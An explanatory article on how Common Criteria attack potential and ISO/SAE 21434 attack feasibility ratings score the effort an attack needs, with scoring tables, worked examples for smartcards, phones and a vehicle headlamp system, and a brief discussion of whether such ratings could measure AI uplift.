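# Attack feasibility and attack potential ratings, and whether they can measure how much an AI model lowers the barrier to harm

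## Why security standards rate effort instead of frequency

Attack potential and attack feasibility are ratings of how much effort an attack on a product would take. Security engineers use attack potential under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT products such as smartcards, firewalls and operating systems. They use attack feasibility under ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Both ratings depend on the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment the attack requires. Neither estimates how often the attack will happen.

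Leaving out frequency seems odd because elsewhere in engineering, risk usually combines frequency with harm. The reasons for leaving it out are relevant to the newer question of whether the same ratings could measure how much an AI model lowers the barrier to causing harm.

### Why failure rates do not carry over

An engineer can find out how often a relay fails by running several hundred relays and counting the failures. Heat, vibration and wear will affect next year's relays much as they affected last year's, so the engineer can use the count to estimate future failures per million hours or the probability that a relay will last ten years. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked whether security could be measured in the same way, by counting breaches instead of failures. Much of the analogy held up, but time was a problem.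 Reliability engineers usually assume that a faulty system is liable to fail whenever it runs, whereas a system full of security holes can run indefinitely without a breach if nobody attacks it. Ten years without a breach may therefore mean either that the system is secure or that nobody tried to attack it.

Littlewood and colleagues proposed to replace time with the attacker's effort, a quantity that would take in money, elapsed time, experience and ability. Reliability theory works with the probability that a device survives beyond a given time. Their counterpart was

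R(e) = P(E > e),

in which E is the effort that the next breach will take, and R(e) is the probability that the system withstands an attacker who spends effort e. Effort also covers cases where time makes no sense. The offer of a bribe takes a moment, and its chance of success depends on the size of the bribe. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* likewise treats effort as a compound of education, skill, experience, resources and several kinds of time, from processor hours to working hours.

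A system's owner would still like to know the chance of a breach in the next five years. Estimating it requires knowing how breaches depend on effort and how much effort attackers will spend per year. The yearly effort is hard to discover and depends heavily on who takes an interest in the system, so Littlewood and colleagues left it out and treated security as resistance to a stated amount of effort. They had a precedent in nuclear engineering, where the probability that a reactor's protection system fails when needed is a fair measure of that system and should not depend on the number of emergencies per year.

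Attackers also choose when and where to strike. Chance failures are scattered across the parts of a system, so engineers can guard against them by adding spares. *Improving System Reliability against Rational Attacks* gives an example in which nine components vote on an output and each is right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If an attacker takes over five of the nine, reliability falls to zero, and the system would do better to trust a single component picked at random, for a reliability of 4/9 × 0.90, or 0.40. Gaertner (2003), in *Byzantine Failures and Security*, raised a related difficulty about networks that tolerate a fixed share of misbehaving machines. Engineers can compute the probability that hardware faults will stay within that share, but the same probability is difficult to compute for attackers.

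Attackers also learn from failed attempts. Someone who has tried half of all possible passwords without success has halved the remaining search and could sell the list. Attackers drop methods that fail and invent ones that nobody imagined when the system was new, so the mix of attacks never settles into the fixed pattern that reliability estimates depend on. Littlewood and colleagues were tentative about this last point, because designers also fail to foresee some natural conditions, and the two kinds of surprise may look alike to the system's owner.

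### Two standards that rate effort

Common Criteria uses a score for the least effort an attack needs to succeed, which is simpler than a probability curve. A manufacturer submits a product to an evaluation laboratory, which examines and tests it, and a national authority certifies the product if it passes. Government bodies from Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored the evaluators' handbook, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (1999).

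The laboratory examines a target of evaluation (TOE), which may be a whole product, part of one, or several products together. The handbook's example is a firewall that can also encrypt traffic. The laboratory can evaluate it with encryption switched off, leave encryption on and check only whether an intruder could use it to get into the network, or also check whether the encrypted traffic stays secret. The same product could therefore receive three different certificates, and a buyer who does not read closely may miss the difference.

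The vulnerability analysis part of an evaluation, labelled AVA_VAN, deals with attack effort. It has five levels, and each sets the attack potential that the product must resist: Basic at levels 1 and 2, Enhanced-Basic at level 3, Moderate at level 4 and High at level 5. According to ETSI's *Methods and Protocols for Security* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, the analysis deepens from a survey of vulnerabilities at level 1 to an "advanced methodical analysis" at level 5. At every level the evaluator tries to break the product, which fails if even one successful attack takes too little effort.

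Common Criteria's *CEM-99/045* (1999), the original text of the handbook, gives a small example. Users of a terminal choose a pass number of at least four digits, with no repeated digit and no run such as 7654. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit numbers without a repeated digit, and excluding the 14 runs leaves 5,026. The terminal permits about 60 tries an hour, so an attacker needs 2,513 tries on average, or slightly less than 42 hours, and no skill or equipment. This estimate does not depend on how many people attempt the attack each year.

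Vehicle makers and their suppliers follow ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which covers the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles from first concept to decommissioning. Its procedure for judging risk is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) illustrates with brakes. The analyst starts with something worth protecting, here the messages that command the brakes, and describes the damage if someone falsifies them: an unintended full stop at high speed, and a collision. The analyst then rates the impact of that damage, works out the attack paths (the ordered steps an attacker could take to cause it), rates the feasibility of each path, and combines feasibility with impact in a risk value. The standard accordingly defines risk in terms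 of impact and attack feasibility, using feasibility where a safety engineer would expect a frequency.

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but vehicle makers commonly follow it to meet a requirement of UN Regulation No. 155. In countries that apply the regulation, a maker must show that it has a sound cybersecurity management system before it can get approval for a new type of vehicle.

The two ratings are easy to confuse because attack potential measures difficulty and attack feasibility measures ease. An attack that a beginner can finish in an afternoon with a downloaded program has a low attack potential and a high attack feasibility, while one that takes a team of specialists eight months has a high attack potential and a very low attack feasibility.

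### The five factors

The definitions and levels in this table follow Common Criteria's evaluation methodology, *CEM:2022* (2022). The burglars and thieves are only illustrations.

| Factor | What it covers | Levels, from least to most effort | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | From one day or less to more than six months | Trying every code on a three-digit bicycle lock takes under an hour; a six-digit lock takes weeks |
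| Specialist expertise | General skill with this type of product or attack | Layman, proficient, expert, multiple experts | Anyone can smash a window; opening the lock without a trace takes a locksmith |
| Knowledge of the target | Information about this particular product | Public, restricted, sensitive, critical | The street address is public; the alarm code is known to two people |
| Window of opportunity | How much access the attack requires, and to how many specimens | Unnecessary or unlimited, easy, moderate, difficult | A thief who needs ten minutes alone with a car can find them in a long-stay car park but not at a petrol pump |
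| Equipment | Hardware, software and other tools | Standard, specialised, bespoke, multiple bespoke | Any shop sells a screwdriver; few people can get a machine that codes a car maker's keys |

Expertise and knowledge of the target are related but separate factors. A locksmith has general skill that applies to any door, while a building's caretaker may have no such skill but know where the master key hangs. Window of opportunity also includes the number of specimens an attacker must obtain, because attacks on hardware often destroy the specimen. This factor can rule out an attack altogether. If a device changes its secret key every week and the attack needs two weeks, the attack will fail however skilled the attacker is.

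The factors can also substitute for one another, since expertise or better equipment may save time. In 1999, Common Criteria instructed evaluators to score several versions of an attack where necessary, substituting expertise for time or equipment, and to keep the lowest total. The scoring thus took into account the attacker's freedom to choose the easiest route, which causes problems for failure rates.

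### Motivation

Common Criteria describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but motivation is not one of the five factors used to rate it. The methodology explains the omission by distinguishing three meanings of "motivation".

Motivation can mean the likelihood of an attack. High motivation suggests that an attack is imminent, and no motivation suggests that none will come. Between those extremes, Common Criteria states that "it is difficult to derive a probability of an attack occurring from motivation". Motivation can also mean the value of the target, since people try harder to get something more valuable. But value is subjective and depends largely on the owner. A thief may see no value in photographs that a family treasures. Finally, motivation can mean the expertise and resources that an attacker is willing to commit. A determined attacker will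 probably acquire whatever skill the attack requires, while even a highly skilled attacker won't attack a target that doesn't interest them.

All three meanings enter an evaluation at some point, mostly before any scoring starts. Fear of attack leads a developer to pay for an evaluation, and a judgement about who would want the assets guides the choice of AVA_VAN level. The evaluator then assesses what a given attack requires. The passage on motivation is nearly identical in the 1999 and 2022 editions, so after more than two decades of practice the drafters were still not persuaded that they could turn motive into a probability.

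### From the first methodology to the car

The 1999 methodology scored each factor twice, once for identification (working out an attack for the first time) and once for exploitation (repeating it once the method is known). The drafters had in mind two cases that a single figure for time would not distinguish. In one, an expert finds a weakness after months of analysis and publishes a simple recipe on the internet. In the other, everybody knows the weakness, but exploiting it takes enormous time and resources. The general table in the 2022 edition nevertheless gives each factor one value for the whole attack.

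The method came to the car industry through EVITA, an EU-funded research project that began in 2008 and brought together BMW, Bosch, Continental and other firms with several research institutes. It aimed to design, verify and prototype a secure architecture for the networks inside vehicles, and EVITA (2013) lists a unified approach to analysing security and safety risks among its results. For security, *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios* (Ruddle, Ward and colleagues, 2009) adopts the five factors of the Common Criteria methodology. As a precaution, it also assumes that someone will definitely carry out every attack that is possible and offers even a small benefit.

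The project's risk analysis still needed a probability, because it treated risk as a function of an attack's severity and the probability that a successful attack occurs. Ruddle and colleagues derived one by inverting the difficulty scale. An attack that needs only Basic attack potential got the highest "attack probability", on the argument that many people could mount it, and an attack that needs potential beyond High got the lowest because few could. The result is a rank from 1 to 5, based on a guess about how many people are capable of the attack. Calling it a probability overstates what it measures, because it uses no data on how many people try.

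ISO/SAE 21434, which replaced a 2016 SAE document, keeps the inversion but uses a more modest term, "attack feasibility," for the ease of carrying out an attack path. One of the methods Abouelnaga and Jakobs list for rating it is based on attack potential and uses the five factors from ISO/IEC 18045, the ISO edition of the Common Criteria methodology.

### Uplift

Effort ratings change because tools spread. In 1999, Common Criteria classed the use of hundreds of PCs linked across the internet as bespoke equipment, the hardest category at the time. The 2022 edition classes the same resource as specialised, and it moves protocol analysers, which inspect network traffic, from specialised to standard. Both editions mention attack tools that need little expertise and are created and given away by other people. ETSI warns developers that a system which resists an attacker of High potential on release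 may in time resist only one of Basic potential.

An AI model could be another such tool. People who study the misuse of AI use the term "uplift" for how much more an actor can do with an AI model than with the other tools and information available, such as search engines, textbooks and existing software. If a model only repeats what an attacker could have found just as quickly elsewhere, the uplift is zero, even if the text looks alarming.

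An assessor could try to measure an AI model's effect with the five factors by rating a harmful task without the model, rating it again with the model, and seeing which factors changed. A model might lower the expertise an attack requires by explaining an unfamiliar system, or shorten the time by writing the attack software. It is harder to see how either kind of help would get an attacker past a guarded door. Even if the ratings were reliable, they would measure the effort an attack requires and not how many people want to attempt it, which Common Criteria found no way to derive from motive.

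## How the Common Criteria score is calculated

An evaluator who finds a way to break a product must then decide whether the attack takes more effort than the product claims to withstand. Under the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria methodology, the evaluator picks a level for each of the five factors, adds up the points for those levels and compares the total with a threshold. Choosing the levels is most of the work and leaves the most room for disagreement.

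### The points and the levels

| Factor | Points for each level |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day 0; up to one week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to one month 4; up to two months 7; up to three 10; up to four 13; up to five 15; up to six 17; anything longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
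| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack cannot succeed |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

The highest possible total is 57, and time accounts for a third of it. The second week adds one point, while the second, third and fourth months each add three, the same as the difference between a layman and a proficient attacker.

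Elapsed time includes the time spent finding the weakness. Evaluators estimate elapsed time for the defender's worst case. For example, if users may choose a pass number of four, five or six digits, evaluators assume four.

A layman has no particular expertise. A proficient attacker knows how products of this type behave under attack. An expert also understands the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, and knows the classical attacks and the techniques for devising new ones. If an attack needs several kinds of skill, the evaluator normally counts only the highest level, so a team of proficient people still scores 3. "Multiple experts" applies only when separate steps need experts from strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

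The score for knowledge of the target depends on how closely the developer guards the information that the attacker needs. Anyone can find public information, for instance on the internet. The developer shares restricted information with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement, keeps sensitive information within specified teams, and lets only a few named individuals see critical information. As with expertise, the evaluator counts the highest level that the attack needs.

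For window of opportunity, "easy" means less than a day of access and fewer than ten specimens of the product. "Moderate" means less than a month and fewer than a hundred specimens, and "difficult" means at least a month or at least a hundred. The level "none" has no point value because the attacker cannot finish the attack. Common Criteria gives the example of a site where regular patrols would discover an intruder well before the end of the two weeks the attack needs. An evaluator cannot use this argument for a product that attackers can reach over a network, or for one whose surroundings are unknown.

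Standard equipment is whatever an attacker can readily get, including simple attack scripts and the debugger that comes with an operating system. Specialised equipment takes some effort to buy or build. Bespoke equipment has to be specially produced, is very expensive, or has controlled distribution. If distinct steps of an attack need clearly different specialised test benches, the evaluator rates them together as bespoke. Software can be rated at any of these levels. A script from the internet is standard, a longer attack program the attacker has to write is specialised, and very sophisticated software may be bespoke.

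### From points to a verdict

The evaluator lists the attack scenarios possible in the product's operating environment and scores each on paper, then runs penetration tests where the paper analysis needs confirming. Only attacks that succeed count against the product, and the evaluator looks up each of these in the following table.

| Points | Attack potential required | AVA_VAN levels the product meets | AVA_VAN levels the product fails |
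|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | 1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1, 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 to 5 | None |

The labels are easy to misread because they describe the attacker who can carry out the attack. A product that falls to a Moderate attack resists attackers only up to Enhanced-Basic potential, one step lower. In an example from Common Criteria, a product claims AVA_VAN.5 but falls to an attack worth 21 points. That attack is in the High band, so the product resists attackers only up to Moderate potential and fails to meet its AVA_VAN.5 claim.

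A certified product may therefore have known weaknesses, provided they are hard enough to exploit. This must take at least Enhanced-Basic attack potential at AVA_VAN.1 and 2, at least Moderate at AVA_VAN.3, at least High at AVA_VAN.4, and beyond High at AVA_VAN.5.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker wants to extract the keys from an encrypted storage device. The work takes three weeks (4 points) and an expert (6). The expert needs a design document that the manufacturer gives to its partners under a non-disclosure agreement (3), a few hours with two or three of the devices (1), and an extensive attack program that the expert has to write (4). The total is

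4 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 18,

which is Moderate. The device meets AVA_VAN.1 to 3 and fails 4 and 5.

A one-week difference in the estimate changes the score only if it moves the estimate into a different time range. An estimate of four weeks instead of three would leave the score unchanged, because both count as "up to one month". An estimate of five weeks would raise the time score from 4 to 7 and the total to 21, and the same device would then meet AVA_VAN.4.

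Manufacturers can also use the tables before testing to decide which level to claim. They score each attack that the product must withstand and take the highest total. If that total falls in the Moderate range, the product has to resist attackers with at least Moderate attack potential, so the manufacturer claims AVA_VAN.4 or 5.

The methodology's worked example is inconsistent with its scoring tables. A layman can defeat the pass-number terminal described earlier in about 42 hours. Common Criteria scores this attack at 1 and treats it as below Basic, and therefore unrated. In the points table, however, a two-day attack gets 1 point for time and another for easy access, for a total of 2, and the verdict table labels everything from 0 to 9 as Basic. The terminal fails all five levels on either reading, but a one-point error near a threshold could change a certificate.

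### What the drafters concede

Common Criteria describes the values in both tables as "not mathematically proven" and adds that they may need adjusting for a particular technology or environment. Evaluators should ask the national authority for guidance. Three months of work scores 10 points, the same as a bespoke machine and a proficient operator combined, but Common Criteria gives no data showing that the two are equally great obstacles.

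Adding the factors also treats them as separate obstacles, but an attacker can often trade one for another. In the storage example, a merely proficient attacker with standard equipment might complete the same attack in two months. That route scores 7 for time, 3 for expertise, 3 for knowledge, 1 for access and 0 for equipment, for a total of 14. The evaluator should use the lower-scoring combination, so the attack drops from 18 points to 14 and the device barely keeps its rating. If the proficient attacker could finish within a month, the total would be 11 and the device would fail AVA_VAN.3 as well. The score's accuracy therefore depends on how well the evaluator searches for lower-scoring routes, since missing one makes the product look stronger than it is.

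Evaluators may also choose values between those in the table when a case falls near a boundary. An attack that uses up twenty specimens could score between 1 and 4 for window of opportunity. A design that the developer adapted from a public one could score between 0 and 3 for knowledge, depending on how much the evaluator thinks the changes matter. Intermediate values avoid some of the abrupt jumps, but they also allow two careful evaluators to give the same attack different totals while both follow the rules.

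Expertise and equipment usually go together, since unskilled attackers get little out of advanced tools. Common Criteria treats freely distributed attack tools as an exception. If the expert in the storage example published the attack program, a layman could download and run it, so expertise would fall from 6 points to 0 and equipment from 4 to 0. The remaining 8 points would put the attack in the lowest band. A device that had met AVA_VAN.3 would then fail every level, though the device itself had not changed.

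Several weaknesses that are each rated hard to exploit may deserve a lower rating together, because one can make another easier to exploit. The basic model does not account for luck, but an evaluator may depart from the calculated rating if an attack relies on an unlikely coincidence.

The estimates also depend on what an evaluation laboratory can try. Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, argued from an evaluator's point of view that laboratories have limited resources while outside attackers collectively have unlimited ones. A laboratory can expect to do better than outsiders when access to a product is restricted, but it struggles to keep up when anybody can buy the product and study it at home. If Ruiz Gualda is right, scores are most likely to overstate the effort needed to attack widely sold products, which are also the ones that the most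 people can attack.

### Smartcards: discovery and repetition

Smartcard evaluators score identification and exploitation separately, as the 1999 methodology did, then add the two scores. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, says in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) that organisations that rely on certified cards need to know both scores to manage their risks.

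The method assumes there are two attackers. The first works out the attack, demonstrates it and writes step-by-step instructions. The second follows those instructions to attack a different card of the same type. This second stage, exploitation, may take less time and skill because the instructions already specify details such as where to aim a laser and when to fire it. ENISA acknowledges that assuming the instructions are shared is a worst case, since a criminal group that profits from an attack may not share it with its rivals.

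In the table below, the number before each stroke is the score for identification and the number after it is the score for exploitation.

| Factor | Points: identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour 0/0; under one day 1/3; under one week 2/4; under one month 3/6; over one month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; multiple experts 7/6 |
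| Knowledge of the target | Public information 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical (teams with a need to know) 6/5; critical+ (a few individuals) 9/not practical |
| Access to the target | Under 10 samples 0/0; under 30 samples 1/2; under 100 samples 2/4; over 100 samples 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; multiple bespoke 7/8 |
| Open samples or samples with known secrets | Public or not required 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

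"Not practical" means the attack would be useless to an attacker, for example because a bank would cancel a stolen card before the attacker could extract its key. Such an attack automatically gets a High rating. A laboratory is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking one product, so the row for more than four months applies only when measurements support the extrapolation.

The same amount of time generally adds more points in exploitation than in identification. Three weeks of work adds 3 points in identification and 6 in exploitation, so an attack that takes three weeks to work out and another three to repeat scores 9 for time. The extra weight on exploitation fits the concern about published scripts, because an attack that stays slow after publication is much less dangerous than one that becomes quick.

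Several definitions are tighter than in the general method. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust settings that a manual describes. An expert can implement a newly published attack, devise a new one, or operate equipment that takes more skill than a manual can teach. Equipment is rated mainly by purchase price. It is standard up to €10,000, specialised from €10,000 to €200,000, and bespoke above that.

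Access means the number of cards an attacker must obtain. For identification, an attack becomes impractical at 2,000 cards or n/(1 + (log n)²), whichever is lower, where n is the number of cards the manufacturer expects to make. For exploitation, the limit is the lower of 500 cards and n/(1 + (log n)³). With an expected run of 20,000 cards, the limits are 1,025 for identification and 248 for exploitation.

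Suppose that identifying an attack on a smartcard takes an expert (5 points) three weeks (3), with restricted information (2), a handful of cards (0) and specialised equipment (3). Identification then scores 13. To exploit the attack, a proficient attacker (2) with the instructions needs most of a day (3) and the same class of equipment (4), but no further information (0) and only a handful of cards (0). Exploitation scores 9, so the total is 22.

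If the discoverer had instead extracted a master key shared by every card of that type, exploitation would score zero because the instructions could include the key. The total would be 13, which is not enough for any level on the smartcard scale, whereas 22 is enough for AVA_VAN.3.

### Different scales for different products

The smartcard tables come from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) and replace the general tables for these products. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made the current version part of the EU's certification rules. It also added ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which covers larger hardware such as payment terminals and the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours. The ENISA document also scores identification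 and exploitation separately, but it uses a third set of points. Needing an expert adds 2 points to the identification score, compared with 5 for a smartcard.

| Strongest attacker the product resists | AVA_VAN level met | General scale | Smartcards | Security boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0–9 | 0–15 | 0–13.5 |
| Basic | 1 and 2 | 10–13 | 16–20 | 14–15.5 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 3 | 14–19 | 21–24 | 16–24.5 |
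| Moderate | 4 | 20–24 | 25–30 | 25–34.5 |
| High | 5 | 25 or more | 31 or more | 35 or more |

An attack worth 22 points thus leaves a product at AVA_VAN.4 on the general scale but at AVA_VAN.3 on the other two. Scores from different scales are not comparable, and a five-point difference on one scale does not represent the same effort as it does on another.

The scales also count time differently. For security boxes, a day means eight working hours, and evaluators count unattended machine time at one third, so 72 hours of unattended computing count as 24 hours of work. Both EU documents also make one exception to adding up the factors. An attack that needs bespoke equipment should normally be rated at least Moderate, whatever the other factors are.

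The score for a smartcard attack can also fall as the attack gets older. When the attack is new, the time and expertise that went into inventing it count towards identification. After a date set by the certification body, they no longer count, even if the next attacker uses the same technique on a similar card.

The last row of the smartcard table covers special samples that a manufacturer may lend to the laboratory, such as cards that run the evaluator's own test programs or contain a key the evaluator knows. These speed up testing, but an ordinary attacker may not be able to get them. The evaluator therefore scores the attack twice, once using an estimate of the effort without the samples, and once using the effort with them plus points for how closely the manufacturer guards them. The lower total is usually the one that counts. ENISA expects the two totals to be close and asks for further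 analysis when they are not. It also warns evaluators not to underestimate how much the samples helped, because that makes the attack look easier than it is and can cause a sound product to fail.

Even with these extra rules, the final score is partly negotiated. The laboratory explains the levels it chose, the manufacturer can challenge them, and if the two cannot agree, the certification body decides.

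### GlobalPlatform's objections

GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes specifications for secure chips and their software, uses the smartcard method to rate attacks on a wider range of products. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), the chair of its attack experts' group criticises this practice and says people apply the method to products it was never meant for because there are few established alternatives.

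The objections concern differences between smartcards and modern phones. Smartcards often share secret keys, so one extracted key can compromise a whole class of cards. They run fairly simple software, manufacturers can seldom update them, and the serious attacks are physical. A phone may contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that handles secrets separately from the main operating system. Each phone can have its own key, so a stolen key compromises only that phone unless the attacker can easily repeat the theft on others. Manufacturers patch phones regularly, and network attacks matter more than physical attacks such as those using a laser.

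Some of the smartcard factors measure very little when the attack is remote. The number of samples matters mainly when an attack destroys them, which remote attacks don't do. The extra points for removing a chip's packaging are also irrelevant. A more relevant factor would be how easily an attack spreads to many devices, and O'Donoghue calls such scaling "catastrophic".

The slides use an attack on Qualcomm's trusted execution environment to illustrate a further problem. The attack exploited four vulnerabilities in sequence. The attacker starts with control of an Android process that is allowed to communicate with the protected area. A flaw in a small trusted program there lets the attacker write partly controlled data to a chosen place in memory. The attacker uses this to redirect one of the program's commands and run code inside the program. The attacker then takes control of the protected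 system's kernel, or core, by altering a table that the kernel uses to find its own functions.

O'Donoghue rates each of the four vulnerabilities on its own at only 6 to 8 identification points, assuming one expert, one device, standard equipment and a week or a month of work. The 2025 table gives slightly more, 8 for a week and 9 for a month. Adding the four scores would give at least 24, but ENISA forbids this in its rules for security boxes because the same expert and tools would be counted four times. The evaluator has to rate the complete attack once.

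That rule prevents double counting, but it adds little to the score for the difficulty of building a chain. If the four stages take four months altogether, the attack scores 5 for time, 5 for requiring an expert and 1 for standard equipment, for a total of 11. A single vulnerability that takes a month scores 9, so the other three add only 2 points. If a layman can then run the finished attack from a script in under an hour on an ordinary computer, exploitation adds 2 more. The total of 13 is too low for any rating on the smartcard scale.

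The low score fairly reflects how easy a published chain of this kind is to repeat, but it is a less convincing measure of how hard the chain was to create. O'Donoghue points out that most vulnerabilities are not exploitable, that successful remote attacks on trusted execution environments are rare in the field, and that almost all of them combine several vulnerabilities. Rarity is weak evidence about effort, since it also depends on how many people try. But for an expert, finding four flaws that fit together is harder than finding one flaw and working for longer, and the smartcard table has no factor for that.

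The group is working on a rating method for software, and the slides sketch three levels of resistance. A product at the low level withstands an attacker with little expertise on the target, limited time and public tools, including basic fuzzing (feeding a program random or altered input to make it fail). At the medium level, the attacker has significant expertise and home-made tools but still limited time. At the advanced level, the attacker has high expertise and plenty of time.

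O'Donoghue would also separate general skill in analysing software from experience with one type of product. He or she also asks whether the rating should include preconditions such as local access, existing privileges or a victim who opens a file. The slides describe the victim's involvement as part of attack probability, which Common Criteria leaves out of its score. They list agentic AI as a new topic under the time needed to find and exploit a vulnerability, but do not yet propose points for it.

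## How ISO/SAE 21434 turns effort into a risk value

A Common Criteria evaluation ends in a pass or a fail, but a vehicle maker has to decide which of the many ways into a car are worth paying to close. The TARA supports that decision by giving each threat a risk value from 1 to 5. In the seven steps of ISO/SAE 21434, analysts identify the assets, identify the threats to them, rate the impact, work out the attack paths, rate how feasible each path is, derive the risk value, and decide what to do about the risk.

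*Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) works through the standard's own example, a headlamp system, using a draft of the standard. A body control unit sends lamp requests to a power switch over a CAN bus, a shared line on which a car's electronic control units exchange messages. A gateway joins this bus to the rest of the car, including a navigation unit with cellular and Bluetooth connections and the diagnostic connector, where mechanics plug in their testers.

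### From the asset to the attack path

In the headlamp system, the asset is the CAN bus that carries the lamp requests. Analysts ask what happens if the bus loses a property such as integrity or availability. They call each harmful result a damage scenario, which ISO/SAE defines as an "adverse consequence involving a vehicle or vehicle function and affecting a road user". For example, the headlamp may go out during a night drive if the messages lose their integrity, or the driver may be unable to switch it on if the bus is unavailable.

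A threat scenario describes what would cause the damage. An attacker could make the lamp go out by forging a lamp request, or keep it off by flooding the bus with high-priority messages so that genuine requests arrive late. Analysts can find these scenarios by imagining how someone might misuse the system, or by going through a checklist such as STRIDE, whose six categories include spoofing, tampering and denial of service.

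The analysts then rate each damage scenario as severe, major, moderate or negligible in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. They must derive the safety rating from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Dantas and colleagues rate the sudden loss of light at night as major for safety, but the lamp that will not switch on as moderate, because they assume this happens in the morning. They rate both scenarios as major for operation, since the driver has to take the car to a mechanic, and negligible for finances and privacy.

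An attack path describes the steps an attacker takes to reach the goal. To forge a lamp request, the attacker breaks into the navigation unit over the cellular network and makes it send false messages, which the gateway passes on to the power switch. Analysts can look for paths from the bottom up, starting with known weaknesses, or from the top down with an attack tree. The tree has the attacker's goal at its root and divides it into smaller goals, marking whether the attacker must achieve all of them or any one. Each step in a tree can belong to only one larger goal. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) proposes a graph instead, in which a step can serve several goals. That would suit the headlamp, because an attacker who enters by Bluetooth or through the diagnostic connector also relies on the gateway to forward the messages.

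### Three ways to rate feasibility

Each attack path now gets a feasibility rating of high, medium, low or very low. The standard requires a rating but does not prescribe how to reach it. Its non-binding Annex G gives three example approaches. Breier and Hou (2026) set out the values for all three in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*.

The attack-potential approach adds points for the five factors, much as Common Criteria does.

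| Factor | Points for each level |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day 0; up to one week 1; up to one month 4; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

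The total then determines the rating.

| Points | Attack feasibility | Common Criteria label for the same total |
|---|---|---|
| 0–13 | High | Basic or Enhanced-Basic |
| 14–19 | Medium | Moderate |
| 20–24 | Low | High |
| 25 or more | Very low | Beyond High |

Dantas and colleagues assign levels to each step of the cellular path, but warn that these are samples and may not match reality. All three steps need only standard equipment and allow unlimited access, so those two factors add no points. The table above gives the points for the other factors.

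| Step | Elapsed time | Expertise | Knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the navigation unit over the cellular network | 14 days: 4 | Expert: 6 | Public: 0 | 10 |
| Transmit false lamp requests from it | 7 days: 1 | Expert: 6 | Restricted: 3 | 10 |
| Get them through the gateway to the power switch | 1 day: 0 | Proficient: 3 | Restricted: 3 | 6 |
| Whole path | 4 | 6 | 3 | 13 |

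Dantas and colleagues rate the whole path by the most demanding level of each factor, so the attacker counts as an expert throughout. Adding up the days would give 22 instead of 14, but both are within a month, so the score is 4 either way. The total is 13, the highest score that still counts as high feasibility.

A path can be harder than any of its steps. Suppose getting past the gateway required confidential information (7 points) instead of restricted information. That step would score 10 and, like the other two, would have high feasibility on its own. The whole path would score 4 + 6 + 7 = 17, which is medium feasibility. Analysts who rate the steps separately and then combine the ratings would miss this.

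The second approach in Annex G borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scheme for grading software flaws. Only its exploitability formula enters the rating:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U.

V is the attack vector, or how close the attacker must get. In CVSS 3.1 it ranges from 0.85 for a network attack down to 0.20 for one that requires physical access. C is the complexity of the attack, which is 0.77 if low and 0.44 if success depends on conditions the attacker does not control. P covers the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and U covers whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. Each is 0.85 when nothing is required and lower otherwise. Annex G divides the results into four ranges, and a value of 1.05 or less means very low feasibility.

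If the cellular attack on the headlamp has low complexity and needs no privileges and no help from the driver, then

E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.

This is the largest value the formula can produce, so the feasibility is high. With high complexity, the value would be 2.22. The formula has no separate terms for the two weeks of work, the expert or the restricted information.

The third approach uses only the attack vector. The last column of this table gives the highest exploitability value that CVSS allows for each vector.

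| Attack vector | Attack feasibility | Highest possible E |
|---|---|---|
| Network | High | 3.89 |
| Adjacent, such as Bluetooth | Medium | 2.84 |
| Local | Low | 2.52 |
| Physical | Very low | 0.91 |

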